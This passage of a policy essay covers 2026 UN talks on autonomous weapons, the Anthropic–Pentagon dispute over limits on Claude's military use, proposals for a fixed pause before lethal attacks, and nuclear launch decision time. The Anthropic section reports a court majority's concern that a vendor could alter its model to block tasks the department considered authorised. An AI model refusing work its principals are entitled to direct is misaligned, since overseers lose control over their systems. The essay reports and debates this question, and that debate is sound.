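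A few hours before the group adopted the report, Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase "control and human judgment" set no new legal standard. According to the UN transcript, it added that nobody should read the phrase as demanding constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. The United States, which had objected in 2025 to combining the two ideas, praised the group's paragraphs on them as a critical advance. Since the phrase satisfies both Austria and Russia, it presumably requires neither to change what it does.

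The loss of the clause on mission changes could matter more in practice. A commander who releases a drone over a strip of desert for half an hour has assessed an attack only in that area and period. If the drone can extend its own search to the next valley, it could carry out an attack she hasn't assessed. A late draft allowed only a human to change the target and mission parameters, and on the last day Human Rights Watch asked states to keep that provision. Türkiye was still interpreting a clause on mission parameters that afternoon. A week later, France listed limits on a system's changes to its own mission among the report's omissions, so negotiators probably dropped or severely weakened the clause on the final evening.

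Requirements on predictability also appeared in the draft text and later disappeared. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reports that in January observers criticised the December draft for omitting them. By July the text required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and the ICRC urged states to keep this requirement. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version contains none of the four words.

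The December draft told states not to manufacture or acquire weapons that nobody could use lawfully, apart from a minimum number for training and countermeasures. The chair deleted the corresponding paragraph on 3 September. In the session transcript, the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explains that some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounds like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. The whole flexible approach has this difficulty, because softer language about an existing duty can make the duty look optional.

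The report did include an agreed description of the weapons, which the group had failed to reach for years. The chair said that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. On that reading, a ship's air-defence system with an automatic mode would seem to count even while the crew approves every shot. The description apparently excludes weapons sent against a specific group of targets that people have chosen, such as a particular formation of tanks. A drone sent to find any tank in an area is still covered, because it selects which ones to attack.

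Neither text seems to guarantee anyone time to think. The December draft sets no minimum time for deliberation, and nothing in the chair's account of the final report, or in what states said for and against it, suggests that one was added later. The draft's limits on duration restrict how long the machine may act, which keeps the commander's information from becoming outdated but gives her no extra time to consider it. Because the deactivation clause uses "and/or", a drone that destroys itself after two hours would comply even if nobody could call it back before then. The draft also directs states to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. A state could cite that clause in support of a compulsory pause, but the draft does not require one.

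### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for binding rules had been growing for months when the CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the group's text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 of the treaty's 128 parties (55 per cent). In October, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly.

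Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) formally proposed that the conference start negotiating a binding instrument. Khaama Press reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules. The proposal would probably have passed in a body that decides by majority vote, but a single government can block a decision in the CCW, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it.

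Several formal meetings early in the week were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Negotiators reached a compromise only after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. They did not get to their other main task, reviewing how states apply the convention.

Under the compromise, the expert group will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. In 2028 it will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained that states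 had agreed to talk for a fourteenth year, according to an Associated Press report carried by the American television station WFTV.

Nakamitsu's view has some merit. The previous mandate required only elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature", whereas the new one requires the instrument itself and a recommendation on its legal form. But the states that wanted to avoid binding rules also got much of what they wanted. According to Anews, the instrument is to address how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, which is almost exactly what the United States proposed in September. Any of the 128 parties can still block the result in 2028.

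Governments disagree even about how much further talks would help. In September the United States asked for a mandate of several years, more sessions each year and subgroups for legal and technical questions. Panama suggested that the group meet for no more than five days if it was only going to repeat old discussions.

Supporters of a treaty could take it to the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. That might produce a stronger text, but Russia and India have warned against parallel forums, and the states that build the most capable weapons could stay out. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate in November and still argued against leaving the CCW, because it is the forum that includes the major military powers.

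### The Anthropic dispute

While diplomats argued about which standard should bind states, the American company Anthropic tried to set one by contract. Its agreement with the Pentagon, worth up to 200 million dollars, barred the use of its AI model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains that the Pentagon wanted to be free to use any technology it acquired for any lawful purpose. Neither American law nor Directive 3000.09 forbids autonomous weapons as such, so the company's limit on them was stricter than the government's.

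Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*. That argument depends on the present state of the technology, so better models could overturn it. The Pentagon's argument, that private companies should not be able to restrict military operations, was about authority rather than reliability.

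Negotiations broke down in February 2026. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Military contractors had to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic. The company sued in two courts.

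In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction in March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. Her ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

The government had also relied on a different legal rule, which Anthropic challenged in a federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the case turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to block tasks the department considered authorised.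 Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the government may not blacklist a company merely for enforcing its limits openly and honestly, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Anthropic said it was considering further review, and Lin's ruling on the parallel designation remained in effect.

A worry like the majority's also arises in the debate over human control. A commander whose software refuses a task has less control over her weapons, and she cannot tell the company's engineers what she sees. But the engineers may know better than she does how often the model is wrong. A department that calls "imperfect alignment" a smaller risk than slowness may not listen to them.

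Neither court decided how much human judgement an autonomous weapon needs. The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on Pentagon work. According to a government lawyer, the Pentagon had planned to finish removing Claude from its own systems by 30 September. The Pentagon can use other suppliers, so a limit like Anthropic's would keep AI models out of autonomous weapons only if the other companies insisted on it too.

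## The case for a fixed minimum pause before lethal engagement

Neither Directive 3000.09 nor the Geneva report sets a minimum time for an officer to think before approving an attack. In 2026, Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposed that Congress require by law at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack itself. After years of argument over words like "appropriate" and "meaningful", a number is attractive because an inspector could check it against the system's records.

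### What the rule would cover

Viteznik imagines an intelligence officer on a destroyer. Software reports with 94 per cent confidence that a small attack boat is closing on an aircraft carrier and its escorts, and the officer can authorise an attack instantly. She has time to read the score but not to ask what accounts for the other 6 per cent, whether the radio signal really came from the boat in the picture, or whether the software's training data included that type of hull. Viteznik points out that approving a recommendation after a quick scan could still satisfy American policy.

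Viteznik's five-second minimum would apply by default to lethal decisions about people and platforms such as boats and vehicles, when the engagement is not time-critical. It would not apply to systems that shoot down incoming munitions, such as Trophy and the counter-rocket guns, because physics determines how long they have to respond. Commanders could waive the minimum for operational need. They could also require a longer pause when an attack is hard to reverse, many civilians are nearby or the type of target is ambiguous, though Viteznik does not suggest how much longer.

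These exclusions remove much of the case for speed. In the earlier example of ten missiles approaching a ship, five-second pauses used up 50 of the captain's 53 seconds, but this rule would not apply to her. Viteznik still accepts that the minimum pause will be a disadvantage if China or Russia fields weapons that attack at machine speed.

The exclusion is flawed, however, because it depends on identifying the target correctly. If an air-defence computer mistakes an aircraft for a missile, as a Patriot battery's did before the battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, that mistake also removes the pause.

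### What drivers can take in, and when

Viteznik bases her five-second pause on two kinds of research. The lower end comes from studies of drivers taking over from automated cars. She reports that people need about three seconds to form even minimal situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around them, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Their awareness keeps improving until about seven seconds, then improves more slowly. The upper end comes from experiments in which soldiers' position data was ten seconds out of date. Five seconds is midway between three and seven, and well below ten.

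She does not name the studies, but her figures resemble published ones. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) reports the experiment that best fits her driving figures. The researchers showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway from the driver's seat. Each clip lasted between 1 and 20 seconds and included four or six other cars. After each clip, viewers placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was faster than their own, slower, or moving at the same speed.

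The table combines their results with those of earlier driving studies that they summarise.

| What the driver or viewer had to do | Time |
|---|---|
| Look away from another task | 0.5 seconds on average |
| Put hands on the wheel | 1.5 seconds on average |
| Check the mirrors | About 3 seconds on average |
| Get past a hazard safely | Few managed with 2 seconds' warning; driving was much safer with 5 or 8 |
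| Count the surrounding cars | Improved up to about 7 seconds |
| Detect a hidden pedestrian as well as a driver already in control | At least 8 seconds |
| Place the cars along the road | Improved up to about 12 seconds |
| Judge the cars' relative speeds | Still improving at 20 seconds |

The comparison of two seconds with five is probably the best support for Viteznik's number. However, her claim that returns diminish after seven seconds holds for counting cars but not for judging their speed, which a driver needs to predict where they will be next. The case of the hidden pedestrian is also uncomfortably similar to the problem an officer faces. A driver with five seconds' warning can look up, take the wheel and check the mirrors, and still miss the person about to step out from behind a van.

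Other researchers get different numbers because they measure different outcomes. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, a paper on how drivers settle after taking control, cites one study in which reactions were fastest with three seconds' warning but safest with seven, and another in which situation awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds. EE World, a trade publication, reports that drivers under no time pressure took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take over in research by Eriksson and Stanton. It concludes that designers should allow for the whole range and not just the average. Lu and colleagues reject any general recommendation because the time needed depends so much on traffic.

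Some of the driving research favours a fixed minimum. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, viewers who felt they had too little time did not necessarily perform worse than those who were satisfied with the time they had. If officers are no better at sensing when they have looked for long enough, that is a reason not to let them decide how long the check lasts. A fixed minimum would also rule out the designs that leave the least time to respond. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two cars' warnings came only about half a second before the cars left their lane, while an average driver needs about 2.7 seconds to react.

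### Old data is not the same as waiting

The ten-second figure probably comes from a Canadian defence report, *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011). In the study, 24 volunteers, all defence research staff or students, each played a soldier guarding a checkpoint in a modified computer game. Figures walked into view one at a time, and the players were supposed to shoot only enemies. They could call up a map that showed friendly soldiers' positions as blue dots.

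In the first and last rounds, the dots were up to date. In the two middle rounds they were ten seconds old, and the experimenters told the players about the delay only in the second of those rounds. Players hit more than 90 per cent of enemies in every round, but with the old data they shot significantly more friendly soldiers, and the warning made no difference. They had become more willing to fire, perhaps because a figure with no blue dot beside it looked like an enemy.

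This is good evidence against trusting an outdated map, but it doesn't set a maximum on how long anyone should wait. The players' data arrived late, whereas an officer who waits ten seconds while watching a live picture has newer data than when she started. Bryant and Smith also tested only two conditions, no lag and a ten-second lag, and called their choice of ten "somewhat arbitrary", so their results cannot show at what point between zero and ten seconds the harm begins.

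The experiment supports requiring the officer's screen to keep updating during a pause, because telling her that the image is old may not help.

### Judging a target

Drivers taking over a car are at best a rough guide to officers judging a target. Viteznik calls them a close civilian analogy and chose them partly because there is so little research on the military task. A driver can see most of what matters through the windscreen and mirrors. The officer on the destroyer needs to know what the boat intends, and much of the evidence for that is hidden in the software's score. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* considers a job closer to hers, supervising automated vehicles from a distance, and concludes from the driving research that people perceive a situation quickly but take longer to understand it.

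The measurements also stop too early. According to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of the driving research, takeover time usually means the time from the warning to the start of manual driving. One reading of that definition ends the measurement at the first visible sign that the driver is physically re-engaging with the controls. An officer can reach for the "approve" button just as quickly without having understood the situation. Lu and colleagues did test what viewers had taken in, but the road was simple and the viewers made no decisions. The researchers warn that their times may be too short because the viewers were alert and knew what the task would be.

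The driving studies also let people choose how much of the extra time to use. A driver with eight seconds' warning can brake after two if the danger is obvious, whereas Viteznik's officer has to wait the full five seconds even if she was sure after one. The studies therefore don't show what people do with extra time when a rule imposes it.

Medical imaging may be a better comparison, since a radiologist also looks for something hidden in a picture. Lu and colleagues mention a study in which radiologists found 70 per cent of obvious cancers and 30 per cent of subtle ones after seeing X-ray images for only a quarter of a second. With unlimited time, they found 98 and 74 per cent. The extra time helped more with the subtle cancers, which supports Viteznik's suggestion of a longer window for ambiguous targets.

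At four words a second, a person can read about 20 words in five seconds. That is enough for the type of target, its location and the software's confidence, but not to compare two sources, let alone ask a colleague. The Israeli officer who rubber-stamped Lavender's targets spent 20 seconds on each, four times as long as a five-second rule would require.

### When the clock starts, and who can stop it

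An officer can also watch the five seconds pass without thinking, but the rule might still be worth having because it costs so little. In the previous section's example of the parked truck, the pause had a 2 per cent chance of causing a loss of 50. Suppose that pause lasted a minute and that the risk grows evenly with time. Five seconds then costs:

0.02 × (5 ÷ 60) × 50 ≈ 0.083

A mistaken attack does 100 units of harm, so the pause prevents as much harm as it causes if it exposes a mistake in about one attack in 1,200. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong and only one officer in ten uses the pause to check, those officers would have to catch one in six of the wrong recommendations they review. It is unknown whether anyone can do that in five seconds, but it is not unreasonable to hope so.

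The five-second pause should start when an officer opens the evidence, and it should run for one target at a time. Viteznik starts it when the machine makes a recommendation. Under that rule, if ten recommendations arrive together, all ten pauses run at once, and after five seconds the officer can approve them all at half a second each. In a headquarters with a backlog, the pause can end before anyone opens the recommendation. Even with the stricter rule, an officer could approve 720 attacks an hour and clear Lavender's queue of 36,000 targets in 50 hours.

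The law would also have to prohibit the weapon from attacking if its operator does not respond. Otherwise a weapon could announce its target, wait five seconds and fire, and the pause would only give the operator a chance to veto the attack instead of time to review it.

The waiver may be the biggest gap. Since the minimum pause covers only engagements that are not time-critical, it is hard to see what operational need would justify skipping it. A five-second delay rarely matters in an attack on a parked truck. It could matter if there were hundreds of trucks to attack, but that is when the pause is most needed. Without limits on waivers, a commander under orders to strike faster could waive the rule for a whole campaign, and the rule would bind only commanders who were already willing to wait. Congress could make this harder by requiring each waiver to name the operation, expire after a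 few days and be sent to someone outside the chain of command.

### Delays at the point of escalation

Two other proposals from 2026 make the delay depend on the importance of the decision. In *Governing Acceleration*, published in Oxford Political Review, Oxford student Anisha Mohammed suggests that governments deliberately put friction back into decisions that use AI. She lists compulsory human review at key escalation thresholds, structured delays for especially risky decisions, and independent teams that challenge the software's recommendations before anyone acts on them.

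Mohammed is concerned with political leaders as well as officers at a screen. She argues that in past wars, hesitation gave leaders time to weigh consequences, justify their actions and listen to dissent. When software presents a recommendation with high confidence, a person who disagrees can look reckless and one who delays can look incompetent. This pressure is a better argument for making the pause mandatory than anything in the driving studies. Under a mandatory pause, nobody has to explain why they waited, and an officer with doubts can use the time without admitting to them.

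But she does not define the thresholds or say how long the delays should last. A first strike on another country's territory is easy to recognise as a threshold, but thresholds are much harder to spot when a crisis grows by small steps, none of which seems important enough to trigger a review. She also admits that the measures would need leaders willing to accept the strategic and reputational harm of slowing down.

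RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), by Dennis Phua, is about the small steps. His example is China's military exercise around Taiwan in May 2024, which other governments could read as political signalling, coercion, deterrence or preparation for war. A government may feel it has to react before it knows which reading is right, because a precaution seems to require less certainty than a conclusion. The other side then reacts to the precaution. Extra surveillance can look like a search for targets, and talks with allies can look like coalition-building.

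Phua wants governments to keep opportunities to reassess a warning before they respond to it visibly. He treats internal alerts, reversible increases in readiness, visible military movements, public statements and commitments to allies as separate steps. He doesn't want to slow the warning itself, and an advantage of his approach is that a government could raise an internal alert and start useful preparations at once, but still wait before sending a ship. This would not help the officer on the destroyer, because the approaching boat may arrive before any committee meets, and Viteznik's five-second pause would not help a government trying to interpret a military exercise.

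### A pause that grows with the harm

A single rule could cover more of this range by varying the pause. Research on automated cars has begun to move the same way. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) proposes replacing a fixed warning time with the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer, which stops growing at a set limit. A military version might be:

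pause = time to check the evidence + buffer for irreversibility

The first part would come from exercises in which trained officers look for planted errors. The second would depend on how much of the harm a government could repair if the attack turned out to be a mistake. The three targets below and all the numbers are invented.

| | Uncrewed surveillance drone over the army's own lines | Parked truck with a rocket launcher, near houses | Foreign frigate in a crisis, before any shooting |
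|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a mistake | Someone loses a machine | Civilians die | A crew dies and a war may start |
| What the government can repair | Nearly everything, by paying for the drone | It can compensate families and change its procedures | Perhaps nothing, once the other side retaliates |
| Time to check | 5 seconds | 30 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Buffer | None | 30 seconds | 10 minutes |
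| Pause | 5 seconds | 1 minute | 15 minutes |
| Use of the buffer | None | A fresh look at the street | A second sensor and a call to higher command |

The drone gets only Viteznik's five-second pause. A one-minute pause is feasible for the truck if its crew needs five minutes to drive away. The frigate is the difficult case because it might fire first. If it does, the ship's defences can engage the missiles immediately under the exclusion for incoming munitions, and a sensible rule would end the pause because the main doubt about the frigate's intentions has gone. The fifteen-minute pause therefore exposes the ship to the frigate's first salvo, a risk some navies may not accept.

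Someone also has to assign each target to the right category. If software does it, it could, for example, mistake an aircraft for a missile and shorten the pause just when the officer needs it. A cautious rule would put doubtful targets in a category with a longer pause and let only a person move them to one with a shorter pause.

Part of the pause can take place while the weapon is in flight. If a missile needs 40 seconds to reach the truck and has a working data link, the officer could launch it after 20 seconds and spend the rest of the minute watching the street. The missile would have to turn away unless she confirmed the attack, since otherwise a lost link would count as consent. A ballistic missile can't be turned away in flight, so the whole pause has to come before launch.

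## The case for and against more time before nuclear use

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, and a missile from a submarine off the coast can take 15. American ICBMs sit in fixed silos, so a president who wants to use them before Russian warheads destroy them has to launch on warning of an attack. Any pause before that launch has to end before the warheads arrive. Advocates of more time want to free presidents from having to decide in minutes. Opponents answer that a rival is less likely to attack if it knows an American president can launch so quickly.

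### From launch to impact

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out how those 30 minutes would pass. Bruce Blair was an ICBM launch officer before he became a nuclear disarmament researcher at Princeton.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missiles' hot exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence that North America is under threat |
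| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call the advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles, and warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 20 | The president chooses an option and proves their identity with a code, and the Pentagon sends the order |
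| 20 to 22 | Crews check the order and unlock their missiles |
| 22 to 27 | The ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to land |
| 35 to 40 | American submarines begin to fire |

These figures fit the formula for available decision time. The first warning comes at minute 1, and the last ICBM has to leave by minute 27. Detection and reporting take 9 minutes, and execution takes 10:

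(27 − 1) − (9 + 10) = 7 minutes

For much of that time the evidence may be incomplete. American procedures rely on two kinds of sensor, infrared satellites and radars, to confirm an attack. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, describes this practice based on a 2011 Strategic Command document, which newer rules may have replaced. If the radars confirm the attack only at minute 15, the president has two minutes to think with evidence from both.

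Estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, puts it at two or three minutes at best, while The Japan Times (2017) reported Blair's estimate of at most ten. Much depends on how long the launch takes. A 1975 RAND report, which the National Security Archive (2019) published, said that the ICBMs would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Blair's timeline allows ten minutes for the last missile to launch.

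If a missile arrives in 15 minutes and the other steps take as long as before, the available time is (15 − 1) − 19, or minus 5 minutes. Russian leaders may have even less time. Postol (2022) estimated that their radars would give them seven or eight minutes' warning of American submarine missiles.

The president alone can order an American nuclear launch. General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, said that his own job was to give advice (Congressional Research Service, 2024). In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair (2018) wrote that in exercises and real incidents key advisers had often failed to join the call with the president in time, and that sometimes none of them had joined in time.

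The haste is partly meant to get the missiles in silos launched before an attack can destroy them. In Blair's timeline, submarines start firing after the first Russian warheads have landed, and US-based bombers take at least eight hours to attack. Blair also attributed the haste to the vulnerability of the command system. An attack on it could leave the president unable to send any order, even to the submarines.

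### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) describes two false alarms. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a Soviet attack because someone had loaded a test scenario into the live system. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused another false warning of attack.

One such alarm woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. As he later told Blair, a caller reported that 220 Soviet missiles were coming, and a second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski worried most about convincing a groggy president that the attack was real and needed an immediate nuclear response. He was about to call Carter when he learned in another call that it was a false alarm. Blair dates the episode to 1979 but attributes it to a defective chip, so he may have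 confused the two alarms.

Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983, had several reasons to doubt the missile warning on his screen, though none proved it false. Ground radars had detected nothing, and he did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. Most importantly, the system reported only five missiles. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds, since five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate with nearly everything it had.

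His argument from numbers worked because the false alarm happened to show only a few missiles. It would not have helped Brzezinski, whose false alarm showed 2,200 missiles and looked like the attack American planners feared. It would also be less useful against a country that has only a few missiles.

Chambers and colleagues point out that people recognised every past false missile warning before it led to a presidential decision on nuclear use. One can read this record as proof that the safeguards work or as luck, a difficulty that the political scientist Scott Sagan called "the catch 22 of close calls". The record also doesn't include the most worrying case, since none of these three alarms came during open fighting between the two countries. Russia had its own close call in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket set off its warning system and President Boris Yeltsin reportedly opened the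 briefcase he would have used to order a launch.

### The case for more time

Blair's main complaint was that the procedure pushes a president towards launching. Officers work through checklists, and everyone expects the president to authorise retaliation at once. In some situations, Blair wrote, the briefing may shrink to 30 seconds and the time for deliberation to six minutes or less. He called this "jamming" the president. General Lee Butler, who once commanded the strategic forces, said that official policy had called for the ability to absorb a first wave of attacks, but planners had built a system that drove presidents towards launching before those attacks landed.

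Officers can ease the time pressure by starting the process sooner, sometimes before a suspicious missile has left the ground. The president then has more time to decide, but with worse evidence. According to Blair, starting early had already led officers to notify presidents of ambiguous threats on several occasions, whereas they never did so during the close calls of the Cold War.

He wanted to abolish launch on warning and silo missiles, and to spend first on command centres and communications that could survive an attack. Submarines can wait months for an order, so a president who could rely on them would no longer have to decide by minute 17 of an attack.

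Andreasen, in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear Use by Increasing Leadership Decision Time*, would make longer decision time the organising principle of nuclear policy. Writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, Steve Andreasen proposed five steps to the Biden administration:

- regular talks on crisis management between the United States, NATO and Russia
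- a review by each nuclear state of its safeguards against mistaken or unauthorised launch
- rules against cyberattacks on nuclear command and warning systems
- the removal of all nuclear weapons from prompt-launch status within a decade, with priority for missiles in silos
- a renewed ban on American and Russian intermediate-range missiles on land in and around Europe

Only the last two directly change the time available. The others make leaders less likely to face a false or confusing warning, or to misread one. Andreasen also wanted the American review to examine devices that could destroy a nuclear missile after launch. These would make a launch partly reversible, although an enemy who learned to trigger them could disarm the missiles in flight.

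Russia might object that giving up prompt launch for ICBMs alone would leave the United States with an advantage. Andreasen suggested that both countries could agree to keep their missile submarines farther from their targets. This would lengthen the flight time of the weapons that leave the least time to decide.

### The dispute over taking missiles off alert

"De-alerting" means changing weapons or procedures so that nobody can launch for hours, days or months, which makes a delay for deliberation physically unavoidable. Christopher Ford, a former American diplomat responsible for nuclear non-proliferation, surveyed the debate over de-alerting in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (2010). He thought that its supporters and opponents often talked past each other.

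Critics said the United States and Russia had a policy of launching on warning, and officials denied it. Ford answered that both countries kept the option without committing themselves to using it. By some accounts, each still had about a third of its strategic arsenal ready for launch in 2008. Both had also spent heavily on submarines or mobile missiles so they would not have to launch in haste.

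Ford saw a trade-off between two risks behind this dispute. "Type A" is the risk of deliberate nuclear use, and "Type B" is the risk of use by accident or mistake. De-alerting lowers the risk of a mistake, but it could make a deliberate attack more tempting. Supporters of de-alerting cite 1991, when Washington and Moscow took thousands of warheads off alert. Ford considered this a poor precedent because neither side still needed most of those weapons. Taking every weapon off alert while keeping the arsenal would be new.

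The main technical objection to taking missiles off alert is that rivals might race to make them ready again in a crisis. Suppose one country needs 24 hours to do this and its rival needs 30 (the numbers are invented). If both start at the same moment, the first country has six hours in which only it can fire. Each therefore has a reason to start early, and each may mistake the other's preparations for the start of an attack. The 2010 US Nuclear Posture Review rejected lower alert rates for ICBMs on these grounds. The objection is much weaker if both countries also keep submarines ready to retaliate, but that leaves part of each arsenal on alert.

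Ford proposed leaving the missiles as they were and reducing the temptation to launch them early. Missile defences, and above all command systems that could survive an attack, would let a president "ride out" an attack and respond afterwards. He thought these measures could reduce the danger of a mistake without weakening deterrence much. But Russia could see American missile defences as a shield behind which the United States might strike first.

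### The 2019 study for Congress

In 2018 Congress ordered a study of ways to give the president more time to decide on nuclear use. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, carried it out. Chambers and colleagues interviewed 33 specialists, held a workshop and ran two table-top exercises. They acknowledged that further research should involve more former senior political leaders, the kind of people who would advise the president.

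They identified four ways to relieve time pressure.

| Way to relieve the pressure | Examples | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Gain more time | Spot preparations for an attack; improve sensors | Even perfect detection adds only seconds or minutes to a missile warning |
| Use the time better | Train advisers; write a crisis handbook; brief the president in plainer language | Senior officials have little time to practise |
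| Reduce the need to decide quickly | Protect forces and communications; develop non-nuclear weapons for some targets | Cost, and rivals may build more weapons in response |
| Remove the option of deciding quickly | Renounce prompt launch; take missiles off alert | A possible loss of deterrence |

Chambers and colleagues made three main recommendations. Senior advisers should prepare for a nuclear decision before they face one. The government should give priority to making its nuclear forces and command system survivable, and should improve its ability to detect preparations for an attack and assess the damage after one. They wanted better assessment because they thought a president would most probably consider nuclear use after a rival had used a nuclear weapon in a regional war. The decision might then take hours or days, and the president would need to know what the rival had hit and why.

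They rejected the fourth way. If Russia knew it could destroy the ICBMs in their silos, they argued, it might hope to leave the United States with a smaller force and a president who would give in. The chance that the missiles will already have been launched makes such an attack harder to plan. They also thought a secret decision to renounce prompt launch might leak. They judged that neither a growing danger of accident nor a safer world had given the government reason to reconsider its earlier refusals.

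The study's own account of American forces weakens this case somewhat. It describes the submarines on patrol as highly survivable, says that the United States does not rely on prompt launch for deterrence, and calls a massive strike on the ICBMs extremely unlikely. Russia would therefore face severe retaliation even if every ICBM stayed in its silo. Prompt launch adds only some further doubt for Russian planners. That may still be worth having, but the study does not weigh it against the danger of a mistaken launch.

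### When waiting is the better bet

A simple calculation shows what the president would have to believe to justify launching on warning. The model and its numbers are an illustration. Let *p* be the chance that the attack is real. Let *L* be the extra loss from waiting if it is real, and *F* the loss from launching on a false alarm. *L* leaves out the damage that the incoming warheads will do anyway. The expected losses are:

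waiting: *p* × *L*

launching: (1 − *p*) × *F*

Waiting is better while *p* is below *F* ÷ (*F* + *L*). If *F* is 100 and *L* is 5, the threshold is 100 ÷ 105, or about 95 per cent, so a president who was 90 per cent sure of an attack should still wait.

The threshold depends on how much of the country's ability to respond would survive.

| *L*, with *F* at 100 | Waiting is better while *p* is below |
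|---|---|
| 100: waiting costs as much as starting a war by mistake | 50 per cent |
| 25: most weapons are vulnerable | 80 per cent |
| 5: submarines and some communications survive | 95 per cent |
| 1: nearly everything needed to respond survives | 99 per cent |

At Petrov's even odds, a leader should wait in every case except the first, where the two choices are equally bad. Survivable forces raise the threshold by lowering *L*, which is why Blair, Ford and the 2019 study all favour them in some form. American forces may already be quite robust. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) cites simulations from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of silo missiles would probably survive a Russian first strike. But a president also needs a way to send orders to the surviving forces. If the attack would kill the president and cut off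 communication with the submarines, *L* could be large even if every submarine survived.

In a crisis, a false alarm can push *p* past even a threshold of 95 per cent. Suppose the warning system always detects a real attack and gives a false alarm on one occasion in 10,000. On a calm day, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, an alarm raises *p* to only about 1 per cent. In a crisis, when the chance of an attack is already 1 in 100, the same alarm raises it to about 99 per cent. Chambers and colleagues list analysts' consideration of the international situation as a safeguard when they assess a warning. It is a safeguard in peacetime, but during a war between nuclear powers it would make a false alarm more believable.

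The model treats *p* as known, but the president may be told only that confidence is "high". It also assumes that launching has some benefit. If retaliation would only kill more people after deterrence has failed, *L* is zero or less, and the president should wait even when certain of an attack.

Most seriously, it omits how a rival may react to the policy. If Russia expects American presidents to wait, it might be more willing to attack. Suppose that a deliberate attack and a mistaken launch do equal harm, and that giving up prompt launch removes a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of a mistaken launch. The change is then worthwhile only if it raises the yearly risk of a deliberate attack by less than 1 in 10,000. These numbers only illustrate Ford's trade-off, because nobody has reliable figures for either risk.

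### An order that the president can cancel

The calculation includes only two choices, but Admiral James Winnefeld (2019) proposed a third, "decide under attack", in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*. He had commanded NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that warns of missile attacks, and had watched many exercises. He thought uncertainty in the vital minutes was very likely.

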